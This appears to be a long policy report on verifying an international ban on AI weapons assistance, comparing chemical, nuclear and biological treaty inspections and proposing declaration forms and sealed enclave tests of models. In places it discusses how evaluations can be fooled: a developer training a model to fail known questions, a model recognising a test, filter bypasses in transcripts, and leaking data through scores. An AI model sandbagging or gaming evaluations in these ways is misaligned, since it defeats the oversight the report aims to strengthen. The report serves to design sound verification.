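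Much of the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for challenge inspections would work for a ministry's data centre, but it also lets the host log off its computers. This hardly hinders inspectors at a chemical plant, but it would hide the evidence in an inspection of an AI model, so an AI treaty would have to specify which records the host must display. Governments might also hesitate to request inspections. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and encourage the accused state to request one in return.

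The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which provides for inspections and accounting of nuclear material, lets a country without nuclear weapons withdraw material from inspection for military uses other than weapons, such as submarine fuel. The country must promise not to make weapons with the material and must tell the IAEA its quantity and composition. The IAEA does not learn classified details of the military activity. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, has been negotiating terms under this clause, which no country had used by 2025.

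Declaring the size of Model M's cluster but not what the cluster is used for would be a similar bargain, but it would give State B much less assurance than the IAEA gets. The amount of nuclear material a country has limits how many weapons it could make, but knowing the size of a cluster would not let State B rule out small training runs.

The five recognised nuclear powers have no duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept inspections, but each has volunteered some civil facilities, while excluding its military sites. The IAEA chooses a few of the volunteered facilities to inspect. State A could likewise volunteer its health ministry's models. State B would then see how State A's officials treat inspectors, but would learn nothing about Model M.

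Rival states have sometimes been able to check compliance with a single measurement that reveals little else. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The banned Soviet SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI has no comparable test. A cryptographic fingerprint can identify Model M's file, but it doesn't show what the model can do or what people ask it.

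### The Trump-Xi understanding

On 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he spoke once of "any military decisions" and later of launching a "major military operation", which would not cover smaller strikes. In the passage that Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes, China's state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI "under human control".

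Neither the US nor China has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. They have not decided which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets in two seconds has still participated in the decision. Liao warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

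Inspectors might be able to check part of such a promise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed "verification zones", the parts of a weapon that AI must not control, such as the system that fires it. Inspectors would examine only those parts, so the rest of the weapon could stay secret. CSET acknowledges that the idea needs more research. If it worked, inspections could show that a drone cannot fire on its own, but not how carefully a person considered the order to fire.

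Inspectors have no such boundary for weapons assistance, since a scientist can read Model M's answer on a screen and walk to the laboratory. The understanding doesn't cover that kind of help, and it is currently only a confidence-building measure.

### Options for Model M

State A has five broad choices, which it can combine.

| What State A does | What State B learns | What State B still cannot tell |
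|---|---|---|
| Declares that Model M exists | The size of the cluster and the model's origin, if the declaration is true | What people ask the model |
| Declares its purpose | A statement that later evidence might contradict | Whether the statement is true |
| Has a cleared national body test it | That State A has some means of catching its own violations | How frank the body's report is |
| Allows inspection with limits | Whether a sample of projects looks lawful | What happens outside the sample |
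| Excludes it openly | That the treaty offers no assurance about Model M | Everything else about it |

The most useful fact in a declaration of existence would be where Model M came from. If Model M is Model H with weaker refusals, State B can apply what joint testers found when they tested Model H with its protections off. If the ministry has trained it further on secret data, those findings no longer hold. A declaration of purpose should also be specific. "Peaceful purposes only" is almost impossible to disprove, but an engineer could contradict a statement that nobody in the biodefence laboratory has an account.

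Testers with security clearances could examine subjects that ordinary evaluators may not see. A partial precedent in the United States is the voluntary testing that the National Security Agency runs under a June 2026 executive order, which Broadband Breakfast describes as an AI cybersecurity order. But the agency belongs to the Pentagon, and State B would expect a similar body in State A to protect the ministry. Suppose State B thinks there is a 20% chance that State A is cheating, and that State A would obtain a clean report 95% of the time if honest and 90% of the time if cheating. A clean report would lower State B's estimate only to about 19%. The body would be more useful for auditing who uses Model M and for what, because a minister might not know what his own laboratories are doing.

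Limited inspections could use random selection, as managed access does. Suppose the ministry lists 40 projects that use Model M and inspectors choose eight. If one of the 40 were weapons work, they would have a 20% chance of picking it. If five were, the chance of picking at least one would be 69%. These figures assume that inspectors would recognise weapons work and that the ministry lists every project, since a small team left off the list could not be selected.

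Openly excluding government and military models from inspections would at least avoid falsely reassuring State B, which would know to rely on its own intelligence. The ban itself should still apply to these models. The exclusion also needs a boundary like the one in Recital 24, or State A could shield any civilian model it didn't want inspected by lending it to the ministry.

State A will want the same concessions from State B. In November, Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official who now works on national security at OpenAI, advised those who enter US-China talks on AI to consider what information they can expect in return for their own.

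The easiest concession for State A may be to separate the ministry's biology from its other work. Biodefence staff would use their own copy of Model M, on a network that State B's inspectors could visit under managed access, and the ministry would close their accounts on the copy used for intelligence and targeting. Much biodefence research is less secret than target lists, and State B has most reason to worry about biological weapons there. State B would still have to rely on State A's assurance that nobody used the other copy for weapons work.

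## National declarations and the record of the Biological Weapons Convention

State A's assurance about Model M would carry more weight if the ministry gave it in writing every year, answering the same questions that every other member of the ban answers. Such a formal statement is called a declaration. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged declarations since 1987 with no inspectors to check them, so their experience is good evidence of what AI declarations could achieve on their own.

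### What members agreed to exchange

A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. These options were of little use in April 1979, when an outbreak of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could determine which explanation was true.

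In September 1986 members agreed to exchange information every year to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). The unit is the convention's small secretariat. Experts from 39 states met in Geneva the following spring to draw up the forms. Members added three subjects in 1991 (laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants), and in 2011 they dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists. Six forms remain:

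| Form | What the state declares | What outsiders could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| A | Laboratories with very high safety standards; biological defence programmes | Satellite images, published research, budgets |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | Medical journals, health organisations' reports |
| C | How it encourages scientists to publish relevant research | The journals |
| E | Laws and regulations | The texts |
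| F | Past offensive and defensive research programmes | Archives, accounts by former staff |
| G | Vaccine production plants | Medicine licences, company records |

States file their declarations by 15 April for the previous calendar year. Since 1991 they have been able to tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for any form.

### Who files and who reads

Members disagree about whether the exchange is obligatory or only encouraged. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues think this probably helps explain the low participation. Until 2021, no more than half of the members had filed in any year, and review conferences in 1996, 2006 and 2011 all acknowledged that too few states took part.

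Participation has improved since then. In 2023, 104 states filed. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) reported that 108 had filed by 12 September 2025, and the unit expected the year's total to pass the record of 113, apparently set in 2024. But 113 is only about 60% of the convention's 189 members, after nearly four decades of reminders, workshops and simpler forms.

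Member states can read every declaration, but the public can read one only if the state that filed it agrees. Shearer and colleagues found that 31 of the 104 declarations from 2023 were public. Independent researchers, who might have time to compare declarations with other evidence, therefore cannot see most of them.

Nobody has the job of checking the declarations. The Implementation Support Unit collects and distributes them and tracks who has filed, and its four staff also organise the convention's meetings. Members created the unit only in 2006. When the exchange of declarations began, the UN refused to pay for it from its regular budget, and members did not explicitly promise to pay either. For years the UN just forwarded each declaration in whatever form and language it arrived in.

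Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 people from inside and outside national delegations and concluded that the declarations have not made a meaningful difference to confidence in compliance. They found it unclear how much governments use the information, and a government that doubts anyone will read its declaration has little reason to prepare a good one.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and was one of the three governments that formally administered it, but it expanded its biological weapons programme after joining. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to develop civilian medicines and employed tens of thousands of people at its height. From 1987 Moscow filed declarations while the programme continued.

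Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites the case as evidence that relying on states' own reports is dangerous. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed, and Russia used the new Form F to declare that offensive work had continued until March of that year.

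The forms made the deception easier because, before 1991, none of them included a direct question about offensive work. A government could give a laboratory's correct name, address and safety level, describe its work as vaccine research, and leave other states with nothing definite to challenge. Moscow might have lied in answer to a direct question, but the lie would have been specific and on record. The programme was exposed only by a defector, and Moscow admitted it in a declaration only under a new government.

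### The visits of 1992 to 1994

In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to open their biological sites to one another. Their joint statement allowed visits to non-military sites at any time, with unrestricted access, sampling, staff interviews and recording. Visits to military sites were to follow.

American and British teams visited several former Biopreparat sites in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain, including Pfizer plants. Both sides came away suspicious. Western visitors saw production capacity that seemed excessive for civilian needs, and Russian visitors reportedly questioned the purpose of a Pfizer plant that the US government had built for biological weapons during the Second World War.

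The visits stopped in 1994 because the three governments could not agree on terms for military sites, and the talks gradually ended over the next few years. Russia's military biological institutes have stayed closed to Western inspectors. The US State Department still reports that Russia has an offensive programme, which Moscow denies.

State B should expect similar trouble with State A. Model H resembles the civilian sites, which opened fairly quickly once leaders wanted them to, and Model M resembles the military ones. The visits also show that access can raise new suspicions, so negotiators should agree in advance how a host can respond to what visitors find.

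### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1994 the convention's members set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have made declarations compulsory and created an international organisation to check them. Its staff would have visited declared sites chosen at random, and members could have requested investigations of suspected violations.

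On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that further amendments could not fix it. American officials had three main objections:

- **Detection.** They argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, because a weapons programme needs little space and uses the same equipment as peaceful research. Supporters, including the European Union, replied that no inspection system could promise to catch everyone. They wanted to make cheating riskier and give states an accepted way to pursue their doubts.
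- **Biological defence.** Declarations and visits might show an enemy which diseases American defences could not handle. Supporters pointed out that the draft let the host restrict what visitors saw.
- **Trade secrets.** American drug companies feared that visitors would learn how they made their products. Supporters replied that chemical weapons inspectors had been visiting commercial plants since 1997 under rules that protect company secrets.

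The American objection about detection was too broad, since it would also count against many agreements that governments consider worthwhile. The objection about trade secrets was stronger than the chemical comparison suggests. A biotechnology company's main asset may be a single strain of microbe, which a visitor could carry away in a sample. The problem is worse for the parameters of Model H, because a copy of the file is the whole product.

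Some other governments also wanted changes, particularly on export controls, so the protocol might have failed even with American support. Members suspended that year's review conference in December after the United States tried to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. When it resumed in 2002, they agreed on a modest programme of meetings but, unlike at earlier conferences, did not adopt a final declaration.

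Members have never formally abolished the Ad Hoc Group. The decision that created the current negotiations left the group's mandate unchanged, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

### The talks that end in December 2026

The 2022 review conference created the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention and put verification back on the agenda. The group covers seven subjects, including declarations, verification and national laws, and may recommend legally binding measures. It decides by consensus, so one government can block the result. Members disagree about voluntary steps such as inviting foreign experts to a laboratory. Some consider them useful trials of future verification, while others consider them a distraction from it, according to CBW Events (2025).

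States have often struggled to reach consensus even on procedure. The 119 delegations at the December 2025 annual meeting could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, so they closed the three-day meeting on its first day, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

In August 2026, the Working Group finished the section on declarations and nearly finished the one on verification. By the end of the session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft formally or informally, according to CBW Events. That figure overstates how close they are to a final agreement. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that agreement on a paragraph lapses if members do not accept the whole document. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. Controls on the transfer of biological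 materials and technology remain deeply contested, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

The section on verification mostly settles which subjects another working group should discuss, and it also would not create a verification system. In August the Dutch facilitator based the proposed list of subjects on Article I of the convention, covering prohibited activities, biological agents and their quantities, and equipment.

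The group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026. The annual meeting on 14–16 December should then set the dates of the 2027 review conference, which would decide on the recommendations. The review conference after that is not due until 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process risked "imploding" if the December session failed.

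### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how the system would work.

The United States appears to have published no technical design since then. CBW Events reported that the US delegation questioned wording on legally binding verification at the August 2026 session. The publication's daily accounts of the session mention no US presentation of an AI system.

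AI could plausibly help with the reading that nobody now does. A program could translate every declaration, compare it with earlier years, and search scientific papers, patents and trade records for laboratories or projects that a state had left out. It would do this far faster than four officials could. But about 40% of members file no declarations for it to read, and its findings would only be leads for people to investigate.

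Rival governments would also have to trust the system. If an American company trained it on data that other governments could not see, Russia and China would probably trust its conclusions no more than they trust American officials. They would accept an open-weight model more easily, because each government could repeat the analysis. They would probably still want a person to check any accusation, since models can make confident mistakes.

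### Lessons for AI declarations

The Soviet declarations could be partly accurate because the forms let a government describe its own purposes. A declaration form for AI should require facts that other states can compare with evidence, such as a model's fingerprint, the number of chips at a site or the date when testing ended. It should also include a few direct questions about prohibited work, so that a cheating government has to lie explicitly.

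Fewer than a third of the 2023 Biological Weapons Convention declarations were public because states had to opt in to publication. AI declarations should be public by default, with states allowed to mark an answer as secret if they give a reason. Readers could then at least see which answers were withheld. Some information, such as the exact location of a military computing cluster, could go in an annex for members only.

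If officials needed two weeks to read and check each declaration, 113 declarations would take 226 weeks, or about a year's work for five full-time staff. The Convention's Implementation Support Unit has four people and many other duties. To follow up on declarations, an AI secretariat would need funding for a larger staff, the power to send written questions to governments, and permission to publish how long each government took to reply.

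**Small states should get help with filing.** A missing declaration may only mean that one overworked official never got to it. During the August talks, several delegations often had just one person available. Comoros, which joined the convention in 2025, held a workshop that July to prepare officials for duties including the declarations. Most members of an AI ban would have no advanced AI developer, so they could file a short declaration covering their laws, large data centres and government use of AI.

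States should face consequences for failing to file declarations. About 76 members did not file in the record year, and nothing happened to them. When many honest states fail to file, a missing declaration is only weak evidence of cheating. Suppose State B thinks there is a 20% chance that another state is cheating, and that 40% of honest states and 50% of cheats fail to file. A missing declaration would raise its estimate only to about 24%. If help with filing and penalties for not filing cut the honest figure to 5%, a missing declaration would raise the estimate to 71%.

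Penalties could begin with a published list of missing declarations. A state that missed two years in a row, after an offer of help, could lose its vote and its access to other members' test results. These penalties would give cheating states a strong reason to file false declarations instead, but that would still be an improvement, because an engineer or a foreign intelligence service can contradict a specific false statement.

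### A one-page declaration form

The form below applies these lessons and is filled in with invented answers for State A, covering the year to 31 March 2027. A state may answer "none", "not known" or "withheld" with a reason, but may not leave any line blank.

| Question | State A's answer | How others could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which law forbids supplying models that give meaningful uplift, and whom does it exempt? | AI Weapons Assistance Act; exempts the armed forces | Read the law |
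| 2. What did regulators examine, and what changed? | Three models; one launch delayed by five weeks over weak filters | Ask the company; compare launch dates |
| 3. Which sites have over 1,000 advanced AI chips? | Four sites with 61,000 chips, including 5,000 at the defence ministry | Chip sales, satellite images, visits |
| 4. Which hosted models need a finding? | Model H: safeguard claim; testing ended 1 February; finding lapses 1 May; fingerprint attached | Visit servers; re-run logged answers |
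| 5. Which open-weight models has a company released? | Model O: capability claim; fingerprint and test report attached | Download and test it |
| 6. Which accounts had no filters? | Two: a vaccine institute, and one found by an audit after nine days | Inspect the company's logs |
| 7. Which advanced models do the government and armed forces run? | Model M: a copy of Model H with weaker refusals; no further training | Compare fingerprints under managed access |
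| 8. Who uses them for biology? | 46 biodefence staff, on a separate network | Visit the network; interview staff |
| 9. What other military uses do they have? | Withheld: defence secrecy | Intelligence only |
| 10. Has any official used AI for prohibited weapons work? | None known | Insiders, intelligence |
| 11. Who answers questions about this form? | A named official; replies within 20 business days | Send a question |

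The fourth and seventh answers are most informative together. By claiming that safeguards protect Model H, State A concedes that the model could give meaningful uplift without them. It then declares that the defence ministry runs a copy, Model M, with weaker refusals. State B can conclude from these answers that Model M could probably help with weapons work, and that the case for compliance depends on who uses it and for what.

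State B learns nothing about military use from the ninth answer except that State A refuses to discuss it. State B's sensible next step would be to request a visit to the biodefence network, the only part of the ministry's work with Model M that State A has offered to describe.

Model H's safeguard finding lapses 16 days after the 15 April deadline, so an annual form would soon be out of date. State A should have to update the affected line of the form within ten days whenever a finding lapses, a company releases a new model, or the ministry retrains Model M. Otherwise State B could rely on an outdated description for most of a year.

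## Sharing test results with rivals without spreading weapons knowledge

State A's declaration attaches a test report for Model O but only a finding and a fingerprint for Model H, and State B will want to see the evidence for that finding. State A has reason to hesitate even if it has nothing to hide, because a thorough account of whether a model can help with weapons work contains some of the knowledge needed for that work. The risk that sharing true information will cause harm is called an information hazard.

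### What a test report gives away

The institute's choice of threats shows which routes to a weapon its specialists consider realistic, and gaps in the list show which routes they are not examining. The questions point to the stages where weapon makers get stuck. The marking criteria are more dangerous because they contain the correct answers, and a transcript in which the model succeeded may amount to instructions. A description of how testers got past Model H's filters helps attackers until the company fixes the weakness, and the same method may work on other companies' models.

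The elicitation method is sensitive for a different reason. A rival that learned how State A's testers got more out of Model H could use the same techniques on its own models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that telling a language model to "think step by step" significantly improved its results on many tasks, and that some developers now build the instruction into their products. A developer who wanted to create a dangerous ability could also use a numerical test of that ability to measure progress.

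Sharing even a bare verdict is risky. If State A's institute reports that Model H gives meaningful uplift, thieves learn which model is worth stealing, and a government that had never considered using AI for weapons work learns that it might be practical. A report of uplift from Model O would be worse, because anyone can download that model. The institute might warn other governments privately first, so that they could ask websites to remove the file before the finding became public.

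If the institute publishes passes for four models and nothing for a fifth, readers will guess why. State A could avoid this by publishing the same kind of statement about every model on a fixed schedule. It can't hide the importance of Model H, though, because the declaration already relies on a safeguard claim for that model. The company therefore has to guard the model's parameters assuming that thieves know their value.

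### Five levels of disclosure

State A can choose how much of the report to hand over. Each level in the table includes everything above it.

| What State A discloses | What State B gains | What State A risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verdict | A statement about one version of Model H that later evidence could contradict | A fail identifies a model worth stealing |
| 2. Method summary: kinds of user, hours of elicitation, number of attempts | Grounds to judge whether the test could have found uplift | Rivals see which users and routes the institute ignored |
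| 3. Total scores, with uncertainty and human comparisons | The margin below the threshold, and an idea of how long it will last | Rivals can rank State A's models and measure their own against them |
| 4. Test questions | A way to judge whether the questions resemble weapons work, and to try them on other models | The questions point to critical steps, and developers can train models on them |
| 5. Full transcripts | A way to check the marking and spot weak elicitation | Working answers, elicitation techniques and ways past the filters |

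A verdict alone would barely change State B's view. With a method summary and total scores, State B could calculate for itself, for example, the highest success rate consistent with a run of failures. The danger rises sharply at the fourth level. Once the institute shares its questions, it cannot make them secret again and would have to write new ones.

State A could vary the level of detail within the report, releasing full transcripts for harmless stand-in tasks, such as the petunia exercise, and only total scores for real weapons subjects. State B could then check how well the institute marked answers and drew out the model's abilities on the harmless tasks. A dishonest institute might work carefully only on the tasks it expected to publish, so State B should choose the tasks to be published at random after testing ends.

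State B would still depend on State A's testers for the weapons subjects. It could avoid this by running its own secret questions on Model H, if State A could be sure that the model would not leak and State B could be sure that its questions would stay secret. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s.

### How warhead inspectors hid the data

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan for inspectors to monitor plutonium and uranium that the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes. Instruments good enough to identify weapons plutonium would also have revealed design secrets. The IAEA had to reach credible, independent conclusions, while each state had to make sure the agency learned nothing about how to design or make a weapon.

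Secrecy was a legal duty as well as a military preference. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other countries make nuclear weapons. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that this duty logically covers what they tell an international body. A state that sent a treaty body the full results of testing Model H on nuclear weapons might break the same rule.

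The partners looked for an instrument that could measure freely without being able to extract any secret, and found none. They turned instead to an information barrier, a device or procedure that shows an inspector the verdict of a test but not the secret data behind it. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, a paper by American, Russian and IAEA specialists, explain the design:

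1. Detectors measure the gamma rays and neutrons coming from a closed container.
2. A very simple computer in a shielded cabinet checks three conditions. The container must hold plutonium, the plutonium must be of the kind used in weapons, and its mass must exceed an agreed minimum.
3. The inspector sees only a yes or a no.
4. If anyone breaks into the cabinet, a separate circuit cuts the power. The secret data exist only in memory that needs power, so they vanish.

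According to Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, each side could still suspect the other of rigging the device, the inspector to collect secret data or the owner to make harmless objects register as warheads. The designers also gave the device an open mode that showed inspectors all the data from unclassified material. The measuring equipment received no signal about which mode it was in, so it should have behaved the same way in both. This precaution is harder to apply to AI tests, since a model may recognise a test from the questions.

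The secrecy also made the device hard to trust. American engineers built two prototypes and spent much time tracking down faults that appeared only in secure mode, when they had no diagnostic information. Inspectors could calibrate the device only with unclassified samples, which might differ greatly from the real material.

According to Shea, Russia and the United States came close to a model agreement in November 2001, but their new governments cared less about the project and ended it in 2002. The working group concluded in its final report that there was no technical obstacle to inspections. That conclusion was optimistic, because in late 2001 the partners had not agreed on the minimum mass and were still arranging contracts for a Russian prototype.

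The partners had also narrowed the question by choosing not to establish whether a container held a warhead or part of one, because that raised far greater security concerns. AI testers would face a similar choice. A sealed device could easily report whether Model H got 60% of a set of questions right, but not whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### Proving a match without measuring anything secret

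In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue that information barriers make inspection systems more complex and harder to certify. Their 2014 paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed never recording the secret data. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

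A game with marbles shows the idea. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two cups hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She privately prepares two buckets, each with 100 marbles minus the number in a cup. Bob decides at random which cup to empty into which bucket. If both buckets end up with 100, Bob has evidence that the cups match but learns nothing else about the number in them. If the cups held different numbers, Alice could prepare a bucket to match each cup, but Bob would have an even chance of emptying them into the wrong buckets and exposing the difference. Glaser (2015) puts Bob's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

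For warheads, neutrons replace the marbles. The owner secretly loads a set of detectors with the "negative" of a neutron image of a genuine warhead. The inspector decides at random which detectors to use on which object. If an object matches the genuine warhead, its image fills in the negative exactly, and every detector shows the count it would have shown with no object.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried this with aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. Matching arrangements passed, and the method could detect arrangements that differed significantly. They also calculated how likely a cheat would be to escape detection. Suppose an owner presents one genuine warhead and nine fakes, with detectors to match. The inspector has a one in ten chance of assigning them as the owner hoped.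 If the measurement also misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the owner's chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. A second independent round would cut this to about 4%. A failed match would also expose some features of the objects, so cheating would put the owner's secrets at risk.

This method does not transfer directly to AI. It compares an object with one the inspector already believes is genuine, which a fingerprint can already do for model files. Neither method can show whether a model is dangerous. The useful part is the order of events, in which one side commits in secret before the other chooses at random.

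### A sealed test of Model H

The AI version relies on a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that encrypts everything it is working on, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe tests of this kind. For Model H, a test could run as follows:

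1. The two states agree on the software the machine will run, including a rule that only the result may leave. Either state can rebuild the software from its source code and compute its fingerprint.
2. State A commits to Model H and State B to its questions by exchanging fingerprints of the two files.
3. One side starts the machine. The chip signs a list of the software it has loaded, and each side compares the list with what they agreed.
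4. Each side sends its file in encrypted form. The keys exist only inside the enclave.
5. The machine puts the questions to Model H and marks the answers with an agreed program. It releases the score with a signed statement that ties it to both fingerprints.
6. The machine shuts down and its memory clears.

State B keeps its questions secret partly to prevent cheating. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes a similar device, warns that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them.

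The commitments in step 2 stop State A from substituting a weaker model and State B from claiming later that it asked something else. State B should add a long random number to its file before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise State A could guess the file's contents and check whether its guess produced the same fingerprint.

State A, in turn, worries that State B could fill the test with easy questions to manufacture a breach. As a safeguard, State B could commit to 1,000 questions beforehand, and after the test State A could open 20 of them, picked at random. If a fifth of the questions were unfair, State A would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. State B could not reuse those 20 questions.

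### What the pilots have shown

Trask and colleagues describe a 2024 trial in which the British institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tested GPT-2, an old and tiny model, on five biology questions. The trial showed that the parts worked together, but it involved no secrets that either side valued.

Schnabl and colleagues built a fuller version in 2025 on ordinary processors rented from Amazon. They ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 500 questions from each of three public tests. The table gives their measurements in tokens, the word fragments a model writes in.

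| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processors, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| AI chip, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that running the test in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as running it on ordinary processors alone. They also report a cost 21.7 times that of an AI chip, but that figure leaves out the enclave, so the sealed test cost about 48 times as much as the AI chip. If Model H wrote 1,000 tokens in answer to each of 280 questions, the sealed test would take 42 hours and the AI chip 23 minutes. The sealed model also scored lower, mainly because it had to run in compressed form, which is dangerous for a ban because it could turn a fail into a pass. Schnabl and colleagues expect AI chips with their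 own enclaves to cut the overhead to perhaps fivefold.

Trask and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, on such a chip, a single Nvidia H100. They believe this was the first sealed test to protect both a company's advanced model and another organisation's private questions. The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed, and some concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set on harmful content in a local context. Many of those who wrote the paper work for Google, so it is partly the company's account of its own test.

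The paper gives a computing overhead of less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not the pilot. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review are now the larger burden. The pilot also had gaps that would matter to a rival. The evaluator, a nonprofit called AVERI, accepted that some of Google's code stayed hidden from it. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system exactly, and AVERI relied on Google's own service to check the chip's signature. One chip is also far too little for the largest models, some of which have trillions of parameters.

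In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, contributors from Chinese, American and European institutions endorsed an ideal in which evaluators cannot see the model's parameters and developers cannot see the exact tests. The paper acknowledges a gap between what is possible and what anyone has put into practice. No published pilot has involved two rival governments or measured how much a model adds to someone's ability to make weapons.

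### How a single score can leak

Suppose Model H answers 61 of State B's 100 questions correctly. State B removes one question and reruns the test, and the score is 60 out of 99. State B now knows that Model H can answer the removed question. By repeating this, it could find out which parts of its own weapons research Model H would help with.

State B could also hide a message in the score. If it wrote the marking program, it could make the program ignore the answers and encode something about the model's design in the score. A score rounded to a whole percentage has 101 possible values, which carry less than seven bits of information. At that rate, copying a 500-gigabyte model would take about 600 billion tests. The parameters would therefore be safe, but the scores could still reveal a few details of the model's design.

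The two states can limit both kinds of leak by agreeing on the number of tests, reading the marking program in advance and releasing only a pass or a fail. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, similarly limited observers to certified sensors with an agreed resolution, according to Bucknall and colleagues. But coarser results make it harder for State B to judge the margin, and even rounded results reveal a fail.

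Marking is harder to keep inside the enclave than the model or the questions. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers, so the answers themselves left the enclave, not just a score. A program could mark multiple-choice questions inside the enclave, but the best evidence of uplift comes from long answers, which the British institute's automatic marker often judged too generously. State B would have to either accept unreliable marking or read the answers.

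A sealed test also makes elicitation harder. Skilled testers read a model's answers, notice where it went wrong and try something else, which they can't do if they see only a final score. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system both sides trust might eventually carry out the test. For now, a sealed test works best with a fixed set of questions and cannot replace weeks of work by State B's specialists.

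### Who trusts the chip maker?

Using an enclave means trusting the company that made the chip instead of the computer's owner. The chip maker vouches for the key that signs each chip's list of software. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to break the enclave's protection, which is reassuring if both value their reputations. In their pilot, Google owned the model, the computers and the checking service, so Intel and Nvidia were the independent parties.

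The argument is much weaker between rival states, because one government may be able to give orders to both companies. Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Amazon are all American. A Chinese institute would have to assume that the US government could obtain the keys or knew of an unpublished flaw, and American officials would be just as wary of a Chinese chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-funded states even if their makers are honest.

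Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several makers, so that each side can rely on the result from the chips it trusts. This makes it harder to pass off a false score but easier to steal secrets, since breaking one enclave is enough to expose the model and the questions.

A neutral site would reduce the dependence on any maker. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters of computers that both sides can physically secure. The two states could set one up in a third country, guard it jointly, keep it disconnected from the outside and destroy the hardware afterwards. A hidden flaw is much less useful to a spy who can't reach the machine. Under the warhead protocol, inspectors could also take some of the detectors home to check them. State B could likewise buy 20 servers, let each side take a few apart and use one of the rest. That would catch a machine that someone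 had altered, but probably not a flaw the maker had built into every chip.

If State A still refuses to send Model H abroad, it could host the site on its own territory and let State B guard the room. State B should then bring only questions that it could accept State A learning. Nobody has yet built a site that two rival states trust, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order".

### Sharing methods or testing together

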